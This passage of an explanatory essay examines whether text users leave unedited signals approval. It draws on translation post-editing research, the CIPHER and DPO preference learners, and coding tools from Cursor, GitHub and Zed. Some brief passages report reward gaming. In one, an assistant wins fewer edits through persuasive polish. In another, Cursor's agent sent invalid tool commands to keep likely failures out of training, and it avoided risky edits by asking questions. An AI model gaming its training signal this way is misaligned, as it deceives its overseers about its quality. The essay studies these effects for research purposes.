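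In general, when a user leaves a passage unedited, the odds that they wanted it that way beforehand increase by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*(1 − *s*)). The table compares this with the factor for approval after reading, using *s* = 1/3.

| Correction probability *a* | Odds that the user approves now multiply by | Odds that the user wanted it beforehand multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.5 |
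| 1 | No limit | 3 |

The bottom row describes a user who notices and fixes everything they dislike. If this user leaves a passage unedited, that proves they approve of it now, but it can only triple the odds that they wanted it beforehand. That factor can't exceed 1/*s*, however carefully someone edits. Better highlighting of changes and easier editing raise *a*, so they help with faults that users miss or tolerate, but not with preferences that the draft itself produced.

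The learner needs the column on approval now to decide whether the manager is happy to send this email, and the other column to work out what the manager would have asked for. Even if the manager would be equally content with either order, the choice can still matter to Priya, who has to read two paragraphs about the budget before learning that Thursday's meeting has moved.

### How a learner confirms its own habits

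The gap between the two columns grows more serious when the learner uses the answer to write the next draft. Suppose that the manager, writing alone, would open with the request in 70% of emails and with the background in 30%. Given a draft, the manager goes along with its order 60% of the time and otherwise follows their own taste. If every draft opens with the background, the share of sent emails that do so is

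0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, or 72%.

A learner that treats sent emails as a record of the manager's preferences will wrongly conclude that the manager usually likes the background first. It will keep drafting emails that way, and 72% of next month's emails will open with the background too. More data will make it more confident in this conclusion. If the assistant had started by drafting emails with the request first, 88% of them would have opened with the request when sent, and the learner would have been equally confident in the right conclusion.

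With these tastes, the manager only has to go along with the draft more than 29% of the time for the assistant's habit to look like the majority preference. The mistake persists because the assistant always uses the order that seems more popular. If it instead used each order as often as it appeared in the previous month's emails, the share with the background first would fall from 72% to 55%, then 45%, and eventually approach the manager's own 30%. Assigning the order at random would also let the learner measure the draft's influence directly.

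Rewarding an assistant for short edits adds to the problem, because it can reduce edit distance either by writing what the user wants or by writing text that the user comes to accept, and it is rewarded equally for both. Some participants in *Reactive Writers* accepted suggestions because they were well written, and two stopped reading them in full. An assistant that wrote in a more polished and authoritative way would probably get fewer edits from such people, even if it understood their preferences no better.

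A manager who has been persuaded for good reasons to put the background first would also do so in emails written without the assistant. If the manager does, the new preference no longer depends on having a draft to accept, and the learner is right to follow it. If those emails still open with the request, the order in the assisted ones comes mostly from the assistant.

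## What translation research shows about words that editors leave in place

Researchers have long treated the words that an editor leaves in a machine's translation as correct, and have used them to build software that predicts where translations go wrong. Other translators can test this assumption by judging the same words, because the original text settles much of what a translation should say. With emails, usually nobody records which untouched sentences the sender would rather have changed.

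### Turning edits into OK and BAD

Post-editing is the correction of machine-produced text, above all machine translation, by a person. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *MLQE-PE*, describe how software turns a post-edited sentence into labels:

1. It lines up the machine's translation with the edited version in the way that needs the fewest edits.
2. It tags a word of the machine's translation OK if the edited version keeps it, and BAD if the editor deleted or replaced it.
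3. It tags each gap between words BAD if the editor inserted something there, and OK otherwise.

Suppose the original sentence means "Marta finished the budget on Thursday", and the machine translation is "Martin finished budget on Tuesday". The editor corrects the name and adds "the" but doesn't notice that the day is wrong.

| Machine's text | Martin | has | finished | (gap) | budget | on | Tuesday |
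|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edited text** | Marta | has | finished | the | budget | on | Tuesday |
| **Tag** | BAD | OK | OK | BAD | OK | OK | OK |

The score for the whole sentence is the human-targeted translation error rate, or HTER, which divides the number of edits by the number of words in the edited version. Here it is 2/7, or 0.29. A sentence with no edits scores 0.

"Tuesday" gets the same tag as "finished", although only one of them is right. Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) used this rule to tag about 40,000 more translations in *INDICQE-APE*, and they point out that the tags depend only on the two texts. An OK tag therefore records only that the editor left a word in place, and any conclusion about the word's quality requires a further assumption.

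### Poor translations with few edits

The MLQE-PE dataset consists mostly of translated Wikipedia sentences. At least three professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100, and editors who could not see the ratings corrected it.

Raters' scores for a translation can differ sharply from how much editing it receives. One English sentence describes someone in a cage who "enjoys rubbing the rusted bars". The Chinese translation turned the bars into a pub, and the raters gave it 33. Fixing it took little work, so its HTER, the number of edits divided by the number of words in the final version, was only 0.33. Another sentence describes two fighters who battle to a standstill. Its translation was literal but kept the meaning, and the raters gave it 73. The editor rewrote it heavily, and its HTER was 1.00.

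Across ten language pairs, the correlation between ratings and HTER averages −0.46, negative because better translations need fewer edits. It ranges from −0.14 (English to Japanese) to −0.76 (Romanian to English). A correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

The cage sentence is not evidence against the OK tag, because the editor fixed the fault and the rest of the sentence was fine. HTER counts how many words changed, while the raters judged how much the mistake mattered. This is a reason for a preference learner not to treat a short edit as a sign that the user was nearly satisfied with the draft.

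Translations with low ratings and no edits are a bigger problem for the tag. In a test set covering nine language pairs, Kanojia and colleagues found 1,149 translations, from four of the pairs, that raters had put in the bottom 30% for their pair but that editors had changed much less than usual. The opposite pattern, a good rating with many words tagged BAD, occurred 123 times in three other pairs. Editors left 94% of the low-rated translations from English to Tamil unchanged.

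However, the bottom 30% for Tamil included ratings of up to 82 out of 100. A rating in that range means the translation closely preserves the meaning, so an editor could reasonably have left many of these translations alone. The researchers also deliberately filled the test set with difficult cases, so the counts do not show how common either pattern is.

### Errors that people mark directly

A rating covers a whole sentence, but the tags apply to individual words. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*, therefore asked translators to mark the wrong words. They used the English–German and English–Chinese sentences from MLQE-PE and showed the translators only the original and the machine's version. Two translators had to agree on each sentence, or it went to another two.

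| Share of words counted as BAD | From edits | Marked by people |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 28% | 10% |
| English to Chinese | 54% | 17% |

Editors changed far more words than the translators considered wrong. Even if they changed every wrong word, they must also have changed about 20% of the acceptable words in German and 45% in Chinese. These are minimum values for *b*, the chance of editing approved text. If editors corrected 90% of the wrong words, leaving a word in place would multiply the odds that it was right by about 8 in German and 5 in Chinese, rather than the 10 that the simpler formula gives.

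Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Yang and colleagues told the translators to ignore minor mismatches such as synonyms and punctuation. An editor who replaces an acceptable word with a better one still expresses a preference, so *b* would be lower than these figures for a preference learner.

The difference is even larger for whole sentences. The translators found nothing wrong in 468 of 1,000 German translations, but only 78 had no word tagged BAD. For Chinese, the numbers were 499 and 5. These editors almost always changed something, so an edit was very weak evidence that a sentence contained an error.

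Some BAD tags also come from the way the software lines up the texts. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, give this example of a translation from Romanian:

> Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal.

The editor's version was:

> On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians.

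A majority of the three annotators marked only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal" as wrong. The software tagged every word BAD because it couldn't move words. Aligning the texts to keep "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing" would also have taken 12 edits, so the tags on those three words depended on how the software broke the tie.

Their annotators marked 13% of words in translations from Romanian and 18% in translations from Estonian. When words were marked based on edits instead, the shares were 22% and 26%. The gap is smaller than in Yang's data but in the same direction.

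OK tags can be misleading too. In one original sentence from Yang's data, a man was "impaled on hooks". The machine translated this into Chinese as "was bumped on the hook", and the editor changed it to "was nailed on hooks". The translators marked the whole clause as wrong, but the software found matching words for "was" and "on" and tagged them OK. Those two words survived because the corrected clause also needed them, not because the editor had approved of them in particular. A preference learner can make the same mistake when it looks for surviving words in a sentence that the user has largely rewritten.

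### Errors that survive professional editing

The share of BAD words shows how much editors change, but not how many errors they leave. Sarti and colleagues measured those remaining errors in QE4PE, a study of 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six edited the machine translations in advance, 24 did the main editing, and 12 assessed the results.

The main editors were split into four groups, with three people per group in each language. One group saw plain text. The other three saw possible errors highlighted, each based on a different source: changes that at least two of the three earlier editors had made, a model trained to detect errors, or the translation model's own uncertainty.

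The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the text. For example, they removed the "no" from a finding of no significant differences, swapped numbers and corrupted acronyms. Separately, the assessors marked major and minor errors in 148 passages, in both the machine translation and every edited version.

| Text | Planted errors corrected | Major errors, Italian | Major errors, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
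| Machine's version | – | 55 | 39 |
| Edited, no highlights | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Edited, highlights from earlier editors | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Edited, highlights from error-detection model | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Edited, highlights from model's uncertainty | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Overall, the editors corrected 57% of the planted errors, which is evidence that professionals have checked the text they leave alone. But editors who saw highlights made most of the corrections. Those who saw plain text, as most people editing an email do, corrected fewer than half of the errors. When *a* is 0.44, leaving a passage in place multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.8, and when *a* is 0.6, by 2.5. Both multipliers are higher than the one for the physicians who reviewed replies to patients.

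Correction rates varied widely by kind of error. All six editors without highlights corrected a planted addition, and five of them corrected a title that the researchers had replaced with a literal translation. Four of the planted errors were wrong acronyms, and these editors made only one of the 24 possible corrections. If such an editor leaves an acronym alone, a learner gains almost no evidence that it is correct.

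The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet editors still left 40% of the errors in place. These errors changed facts or reversed meanings, so professionals are unlikely to have noticed so many and decided they were not worth fixing. Some may have started ignoring the highlights, which several editors called distracting because they often marked correct text.

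The assessors' counts suggest that ordinary errors vary as much as planted ones. Across both languages, editing without highlights reduced major errors from 94 to 43, but minor errors only from 190 to 156. If all the remaining errors came from the machine, *a* would be 0.54 for major errors and 0.18 for minor ones. Leaving a passage alone would then multiply the odds that it has no major error by 2.2 and the odds that it has no minor error by only 1.2.

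The true values of *a* are probably somewhat higher, because editors also introduce errors. In Dutch, minor errors rose from 95 to 104 after editing with highlights from the error-detection model. The difference between major and minor errors is consistent with editors often tolerating small faults, but small faults may also be harder to see.

More editing did not always mean fewer errors. In the passages chosen for uncertainty highlights, Italian editors who saw the highlights changed 25% of the text, while those who didn't changed 11%. But the versions from editors who saw the highlights contained 42 major errors, compared with 19 in the others. Each group had three editors, so the difference could be due to the individual editors.

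### Different editors, the same text

The three Dutch editors who worked without highlights changed 7%, 18% and 32% of the social media posts. The three Italian editors who worked without highlights changed 1%, 2% and 5% of the medical abstracts. A learner that treated all unchanged text as approved would infer that the Dutch editor who changed the least approved of 93% of the text and the one who changed the most approved of 68%.

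*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared the words that six editors changed in the same translations. An editor's agreement with the other five averaged 0.41, on a scale where 1 means that two editors changed exactly the same words. Random guessing would score 0.27. QE4PE instead measured agreement on edited characters and found an average of 73%, so how similar the editors look depends on the measure.

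The researchers recommend using several editors' changes instead of one. If five out of six editors replace a word, it is probably a poor choice, even if the sixth keeps it. That works for judging translation quality, but a preference learner serving one manager can't use other people's edits to override that manager's preferences. It has to infer whether the manager leaves more text alone because their tastes differ or because they check less thoroughly.

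An older experiment suggests that at least some of the difference between editors is stable. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people, eight of them translation students, correct German translations of English TED talks, with some sentences appearing twice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the amount that people changed in a sentence agreed with their own earlier editing at 0.82 and with other people's at 0.54. This does not separate taste from thoroughness, because someone can be consistently careless or consistently fussy.

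Editing speed does not reliably show whether an editor endorsed the words left in place. In QE4PE, faster editors improved the translations about as much as slower ones. A professional's speed may reflect skill, so a system that learns from edits could discount the judgment of its best editors if it gives less weight to unedited text when the user finishes quickly.

### When leaving text alone is part of the job

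Professional editors often work under instructions to keep what the machine wrote. The international standard for post-editing, ISO (2017), sets requirements for full post-editing, which should produce a text as good as a human translation. According to *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*, editors following the standard should still use as much of the machine's output as possible, and the standard gives similar guidance for light post-editing.

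Light post-editing has a lower goal, which TAUS, a translation industry association, describes as text that is "good enough" or fit for its purpose. Guidelines from NIST, the American standards institute, define edit distance as the minimum number of edits that make a translation as meaningful and understandable as a reference translation. Some instructions also tell editors to avoid purely stylistic changes and to leave a sentence as it is if they can't quickly think of an improvement.

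An editor who follows such rules will leave a clumsy but accurate sentence alone even if they dislike it. For faults of style, *a* is then close to zero, and an OK tag is almost no evidence of whether the editor approved of the wording. For errors of meaning, the same rules can make the tag slightly more informative, because editors make fewer unnecessary changes. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the factor rises from 4 to 4.75. But instructions don't eliminate unnecessary changes, as Koponen and colleagues found with their students.

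In the test set that Kanojia and colleagues compiled, editors left 0.5% of English-to-Hindi translations unchanged, compared with 29.1% of English-to-Tamil translations. The ratings were fairly similar, with about 30% of translations in each language scoring below roughly 80. Differences in instructions or working habits may explain why the editors left such different shares unchanged.

Light editing can also distort how researchers judge a system. Kanojia and colleagues asked three AI models to improve machine translations, or to translate afresh, and compared the results with human editors' versions. In three of four language pairs, the original machine translation was closer to the editors' version than anything the models produced. A metric that compared each translation with the source sentence, rather than with the editors' version, mostly scored the models' versions higher. The editors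 had started from the machine's text, so their versions stayed close to it, and the researchers wrote that such comparisons "reward conservative editing".

Someone using an AI assistant at work may be doing light post-editing without calling it that. If their employer introduced the assistant to save time, a stiff sentence left in the draft may only show that they edited as lightly as expected.

### Correcting errors and marking them

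How much text people leave unchanged depends on the task as well as the instructions. Kreutzer and colleagues had each participant correct 100 translations, mark the errors in another 100 without fixing them, and choose between the two methods for a third 100. Participants left three sentences (0.29%) unchanged when correcting and 273 (26.20%) unmarked when marking. The translations were of similar quality in both tasks.

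Correcting took about five times as long, so greater effort did not lead people to leave more wording alone here. They had agreed to correct sentences for pay, and once they were editing a sentence, they often improved wording that was already adequate. For example, the machine translated "It was a thick forest" with a German word for "thick" that does not suit forests. The editor fixed that word, but also replaced "Es war" ("It was"), which did not need changing, with the longer "Es handelte sich um".

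Marking is quicker than correcting, but marks are also an imperfect standard. Participants couldn't mark a missing word or bad word order, so some of the 273 unmarked sentences may have contained faults they had no way to record. They also agreed with each other less when marking (0.20) than when correcting (0.54).

Participants also kept some of the machine's errors while correcting more obvious problems. Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone. In one talk, the speaker said, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it now is. In the machine translation, "today" described when the speaker was looking. The editor replaced it with "daily", which still described the looking rather than the ocean. In another talk, the machine turned the name of a program, cadnano, into "Caboano". The editors could see the English original but left "Caboano" in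 place, which means the software would tag it OK.

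## How preference learners treat untouched text today

Preference learners have no common rule for unedited text, unlike the software that tags "Caboano" OK, which applies one rule to every surviving word. If the project manager sends an AI-drafted email unedited, one method stores this as confirmation of an earlier guess about the manager's preferences, another uses the email as an example of a good answer, and a third learns nothing from it.

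### How CIPHER confirms its own guesses

Gao and colleagues call their method CIPHER. It follows the same steps for every request:

1. CIPHER converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. It finds the most similar past requests (one or five, depending on the version) and retrieves the description of the user's preference stored with each.
3. If there are several descriptions, a language model merges them into one.
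4. The model writes a draft from the request and the merged description.
5. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER measures the edit distance.
6. If the distance is above a set tolerance, the model describes a preference that would explain the changes, and CIPHER stores that. Otherwise, it stores the description it used to write the draft.

The last rule treats a lack of edits as agreement. Without it, a language model asked to explain an empty edit would answer that the user has no preference, which Gao and colleagues consider incorrect.

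CIPHER treats an unedited draft as confirmation of the preference description it used to write that draft. If the description says "informal greeting" and the manager sends the email unedited, CIPHER stores "informal greeting" again. It stores nothing about the paragraph order, which came from the model's defaults and will probably be the same next time. CIPHER starts with a blank description, which stays blank if the manager never edits anything.

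Repeated confirmation can outweigh a later correction. Suppose the manager fixes the greeting in the first email, sends the next four unedited, and moves the request to the top of the sixth. CIPHER now holds five copies of "informal greeting" and one of "request first". If it retrieves five of these for the seventh email, at least four will say "informal greeting", and at least three of those will come from unedited emails. The merging prompt describes them all as preferences "successfully being used" and asks for the most common ones, so the result may omit the new correction. The majority rule also limits the harm from one irrelevant past email in most cases.

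The tolerance can also hide real corrections. With a tolerance of five words, the manager's changes to "Dear Ms Shah, Martin", which have an edit distance of 4, would count as agreement.

After a substantial edit, CIPHER can make the opposite mistake and lose the evidence in the text the user kept. The model sees both the draft and the edited version in full, but it is prompted to infer what the edits reveal, and its answer replaces the old description for that email. If the manager keeps an informal greeting and reorders the paragraphs, CIPHER may store only "request first", even though keeping the greeting was some evidence that the old description was right.

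### CIPHER's simulated and human users

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as the user. The preferred style depended on the source of the text (bullet points for Wikipedia pages, for example), and CIPHER had to infer which style applied. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Summaries from an assistant given the true preference needed 6,573 tokens of editing in total, compared with 32,974 for the best version of CIPHER.

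Effort and inattention play no part in this test, because GPT-4 judges every draft before deciding whether to edit it. Gao and colleagues added the judging step because GPT-4 changed every draft when simply told to revise, including drafts that already met the preference, which would have put *b* at 1. With this step, CIPHER's rule fits this user almost perfectly.

Few edits did not guarantee that CIPHER had described the user's preference correctly. Gao and colleagues checked whether each description was closer to the true preference for its source than to the preferences for the other sources. The version of CIPHER with the fewest email edits passed this check 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version needed about 50% more editing but passed 49% of the time. These figures are averages of only three runs, which varied a good deal. But the pattern is plausible, because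 some of the email preferences overlap. Two of the four include a professional style, so an email written for the wrong one may still be acceptable. CIPHER then stores the wrong description as if the user had confirmed it.

Gao and colleagues also had three people, recruited through personal contacts, review 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and others from the assistant that knew the true preference. The reviewers left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited and 77% of the others. However, the researchers had told them which style to prefer and to leave a summary unedited if it matched that style. The reviewers therefore had a clear question to answer about each text, unlike the manager. The test supports the claim that CIPHER's summaries still needed more editing than those based on the true preference, but it is poor evidence about what an empty edit means when people are doing their own work.

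### Three ways to train on the same edit

Misra and colleagues retrain the language model itself, and their three training signals handle an empty edit very differently. For a request *x*, a draft *y* and a final text *y′*, the model being trained gives the final text a probability π(*y′* | *x*).

**Imitation** adjusts the model to make the final texts as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of

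log π(*y′* | *x*)

If the manager changes nothing, *y′* is the same as *y*, so training treats the assistant's own draft as the correct answer. This makes the model more likely to write that email again, including its bad paragraph order.

For a partly edited draft, the logarithm of the final email's probability is a sum with one term per word, and kept words count in the same way as words the manager typed. Suppose the final email has 150 words, of which the manager typed three ("Hi", "Priya" and "Marta"). The other 147, or 98% of the words the model learns to imitate, are the assistant's own. Training on these kept words reinforces what the assistant already writes, although each has less influence than a typed word, because training raises a word's score in proportion to one minus its current probability. The increase is proportional to 0.1 for a word the model already gave a probability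 of 0.9, and to 0.95 for a word it gave a probability of 0.05.

**Preference training** uses the fact that the user changed one text into another. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which maximizes

log σ(β[*r*(*y′*) − *r*(*y*)])

Here *r* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the model makes a text now than it did before training. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. If *y′* and *y* are the same, the bracket is zero whatever the model does, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the email. In the formula for *a*, this amounts to treating an empty edit as if *a* were 0, with a factor of 1.

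When a draft is partly edited, the text before the first change cancels out exactly in DPO. Later words that the manager kept appear in both versions, but after different openings. DPO makes "has finished the budget" more probable after "Hi Priya, Marta" and less probable after "Dear Ms Shah, Martin". These two effects will largely offset each other, so kept text gets little credit or blame, but they need not offset completely. DPO rewards only the gap between the probabilities of the two versions, so kept text can become less probable in both, provided the original draft's probability falls further.

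**Cost regression** trains a second model to predict a draft's edit distance, then trains the assistant to write drafts with a low predicted distance. An unedited draft gets a perfect score of 0. A partly edited draft gets a single score for the whole text, so the manager's email's score of 4 doesn't distinguish its sound facts from its stiff tone.

Misra and colleagues analyse a cautious form of this method, which uses the highest cost that any model consistent with the data would predict. This guards against errors on drafts unlike any in the data, but not against mistaking a lack of edits for approval, because the data contain only perfect scores for drafts like those the manager ignored. Misra and colleagues did not run this method, which is difficult to implement.

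| Training signal | Empty edit | Kept words in a partly edited draft |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The draft becomes a correct answer | Count as correct, like the words the user typed |
| DPO | No effect | Cancel out before the first change, and mostly cancel after it |
| Cost regression | Perfect score | Share the score of the whole draft |

The differences matter most for faults that users rarely fix. In the earlier calculation, a manager who noticed every fault corrected the tone in only two of a hundred emails. A model trained by imitation would learn from 98 stiff emails and two friendly ones, so it would keep writing stiff ones. DPO would train on two comparisons that favour a friendlier tone and none that favour a stiffer one, so it would make the model's tone slightly friendlier.

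Cost regression would underrate the tone problem. If fixing the tone takes 60 word changes, fixing it twice adds 120 to the total edit distance. Fixing the stiff greeting takes three changes, so fixing it 62 times adds 186. The greeting would therefore count as the bigger fault, although the manager minds the tone more than three times as much.

DPO's advantage disappears if the manager really does prefer formal emails and made two exceptions. DPO would still train on the same comparisons, and the 98 emails the manager was happy with would have no effect. Ignoring unedited text avoids treating tolerance as approval, but it also discards real approval.

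### Users who fix everything and users who fix some things

Misra and colleagues compared these methods using edits from two users simulated by the language model Qwen3 32B. Each type of text had several preferences attached, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". The "strong" user revised the draft to meet all of them, while the "weak" user considered only a random selection each time and so could leave a passage unchanged even if it broke a preference.

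The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each user and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on them. They tested it on 200 new requests per task, always with the strong user, so that any fault left in a draft would lead to an edit. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
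|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation reduced the editing of summaries by 43% when it learned from the strong user, but by less than 2% when it learned from the weak one. We would expect this if the model had copied the faults that the weak user left in. The gap was smaller for emails, where the reductions were 19% and 8%. The result for the weak user's summaries also varied a lot between the three runs.

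The experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from untouched text, because a weak user's edits also contain fewer examples of what the user wants. A model trained by imitation therefore has less good text to learn from as well as more bad text.

According to their theory, more data of the same kind might not close the gap. Let γ be the smallest chance that a user turns a draft into the ideal text. Their assumptions include a "balance equation" that links the chance of each edit to the quality of the texts before and after it. Under these assumptions, one round of editing closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between what the assistant writes and what the user wants. A model that imitates the edited texts perfectly can still leave the rest of the gap open, however many examples it has.

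Repeating the process helps, because users then edit the improved drafts. If γ is 0.1, ten rounds leave at most 35% of the original gap. If γ is 0.02, as it might be for a manager who rarely fixes the tone, up to 82% could remain. If the user never notices a fault, γ is zero and the theory does not guarantee any improvement.

DPO's results are harder to interpret. When trained on the weak user's edits, DPO beat imitation on both tasks, which fits the idea that ignoring untouched text helps when users leave faults in. But on summaries, DPO trained on the strong user's edits did worse than no training. Its score of 1.08 means the average edit distance was greater than the draft's length. That can only happen when some final texts are longer than their drafts, so some of DPO's summaries were probably too short for the user. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, also tended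 to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetition before scoring.

Misra and colleagues repeated the test with another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the user. DPO's advantage over imitation with the weak user's summaries disappeared (0.78 compared with 0.77), but when trained on the strong user's summaries, DPO still did worse than no training (0.97 compared with 0.85).

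Combining imitation with DPO worked best on summaries, where it reduced editing by 78% with the strong user's edits and 62% with the weak user's. The combined method still imitates drafts that the user left unedited, because only the DPO part ignores them. On emails with the weak user's edits, the combination did little better than no training. Misra and colleagues suggest that they may have given the two parts the wrong weights. They had chosen the settings by testing how well each model predicted the final texts in a held-out set of edits. With a weak user, a model also scores better on that test by predicting faults that the user left in.

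The switching method tries all three trained models during the test and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the least editing. Its largest shortfall from the best method in any of the four settings was smaller than any other method's, although the combined method came very close. With a real user, switching could favour the model whose faults are hardest to notice.

The weak user is also easier to learn from than a real one, because it ignores preferences at random and so still corrects each one many times over thousands of drafts. Real users leave things uncorrected in a pattern. The manager almost always fixes a wrong name but almost never fixes the tone, so the data would contain very few examples of the tone the manager wants. The experiment therefore probably understates the harm from copying untouched text. Misra and colleagues leave tests with human users to future work.

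### Coding tools that count silence as rejection

The most detailed accounts of deployed systems come from companies that make coding tools. Many of these tools show a suggestion in grey beside the cursor, and the developer presses Tab to insert it. If the developer does nothing, the text never enters the file, so inaction means the opposite of what it means with a draft, where unedited text stays in.

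Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains on these choices. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 when the developer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the developer doesn't, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

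The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the suggestion's chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the possibility of making more suggestions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of coding, the number of accepted suggestions would have barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that developers would not have used. This reduces distraction, but a higher acceptance rate does not by itself mean that developers got more help.

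RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system with a stricter rule. It records a rejection if the developer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes some other edit. But silence can be as ambiguous about rejection as it is about approval, because a developer may ignore a good suggestion while typing quickly or looking at another file. If developers accept half of the suggestions they would want and none of the others, ignoring a suggestion only halves the odds that they would have wanted it.

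*Zeta2.1*, which describes a newer version of the prediction model in the code editor Zed, reports explicit rejections separately from acceptances. The acceptance rate rose by 0.51% and the explicit rejection rate fell by 4.10%. Separating the two lets Zed treat a dismissed suggestion as stronger evidence than an ignored one.

### Coding tools that measure what stays

Once a developer accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of the file, and leaving it unedited is like leaving a draft unedited. People sometimes press Tab without reading everything they accept, as *Reactive Writers* found with prose. Several companies now also check whether the accepted text stays in the file.

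GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains why the company changed how it measures the success of its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub originally aimed for the highest acceptance rate, which risked favouring short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep, and reports a 20% increase. This measure excludes text that a developer accepts and soon deletes, but it still counts unnoticed mistakes as successes and gives longer ones more weight.

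GitHub looks at what developers keep, but it also runs completions against tests, has a language model score them, and asks programmers for their opinions. Code that developers keep is probably better evidence of correctness than prose that people keep, because a misspelled variable often causes an error that somebody has to fix, while nothing breaks when an email says "Martin" instead of "Marta". Kept code is not necessarily better evidence of good style or structure.

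For a related feature that predicts a developer's next edit, GitHub first trained a model on finished code changes. The model suggested too few edits to unfinished code and often did nothing. GitHub replaced that data with recordings of volunteers' editing sessions, which show the order of edits and include changes that developers later abandoned. Finished code alone did not contain enough information about what developers were trying to do.

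Zed has been more cautious about training on what users keep. According to *How We Developed Zeta2* (April 2026), the company collects the state of the code before an edit but doesn't train on what the user then writes. Instead, Zed's small model learns from a larger language model's predictions of the next edit. Zed still uses user behaviour to decide whether to release a new model, with acceptance rate as the main measure.

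*How We Built Zeta2* (Kunkle, 2026) describes an experiment with what developers keep. The editor records a region of code as "settled" once a developer has left it alone for ten seconds. In Simmons's terms, this gives the period for objecting a clear end, but the developer doesn't know about it and may only have paused to think. Kunkle calls the settled text "very noisy" because people change their minds and other AI tools may rewrite the code.

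Zed generates up to 50 predictions from its own model for the same starting point and compares them with the settled text. If none is close, the settled text is probably noise. If one is almost identical, the edit was too obvious to teach the model much. Kunkle considers the cases between these two the most useful. Zed generally trains on the prediction closest to the settled text instead of the settled text itself.

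This filter tests whether an edit was predictable, not whether the developer approved of it. It could still limit the damage from unread text. Code that a developer accepted without editing will often be almost identical to one of the model's predictions, so it would fall into the group that Kunkle considers least useful. But the filter would also discount real approval of such code.

### Comparing versions instead of judging passages

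Text that users keep can be useful evidence even when nobody knows how carefully they check it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In a test comparing versions of the agent, the improved version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often.

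A comparison like this avoids part of the problem with *a*. Suppose developers fix 40% of faulty edits and never change good ones. If 20% of the old version's edits are faulty and 15% of the new version's are, developers will change 8% of the old edits and 6% of the new ones. This drop of a quarter matches the drop in faulty edits, and it would be the same if developers fixed only 10% of the faulty edits.

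The comparison fails if the new version also changes how carefully people check. If 20% of its edits are still faulty but look more convincing, so that developers fix only 30% of the faulty ones instead of 40%, they will again change 6% of all edits. The figures for retained code would be identical, although the new version is no better. Complaints about later failures could help distinguish the two cases, so dissatisfied messages are worth measuring too.

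Treating missing evidence as neutral also has risks. Cursor's training had no penalty for code that the agent didn't write, and the agent learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. The agent would have ended up editing far less, so the company changed the reward. In another case, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent sent an invalid command to a tool. The agent learned to send such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. DPO's neutral treatment of an empty edit doesn't create this incentive by itself, because DPO compares only texts that already exist. But a system that rewards an assistant directly for users' responses also has to set a reward for when a user doesn't respond.

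Companies also differ in how they get permission to learn from users. Gao and colleagues recommend asking users first and letting them withdraw consent at any time. Zed reports in *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* that its training data come only from people who opted in while working on open-source code. Since April 2026, GitHub has used data from individual Copilot plans, including outputs "accepted or modified by you", unless the user opts out. Users who have never opened their privacy settings may not know that GitHub can learn from the code they leave unedited. An opt-in system avoids this problem, but it learns only from volunteers, who may check their code more or less carefully than other users.

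Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. It is plausible that feedback on the whole result will be clearer, since a user can see whether the program works. Clearer feedback on the individual parts is less likely, because a user who returns to several hundred lines of working code has less reason to read each one.

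## Models that discount acceptance

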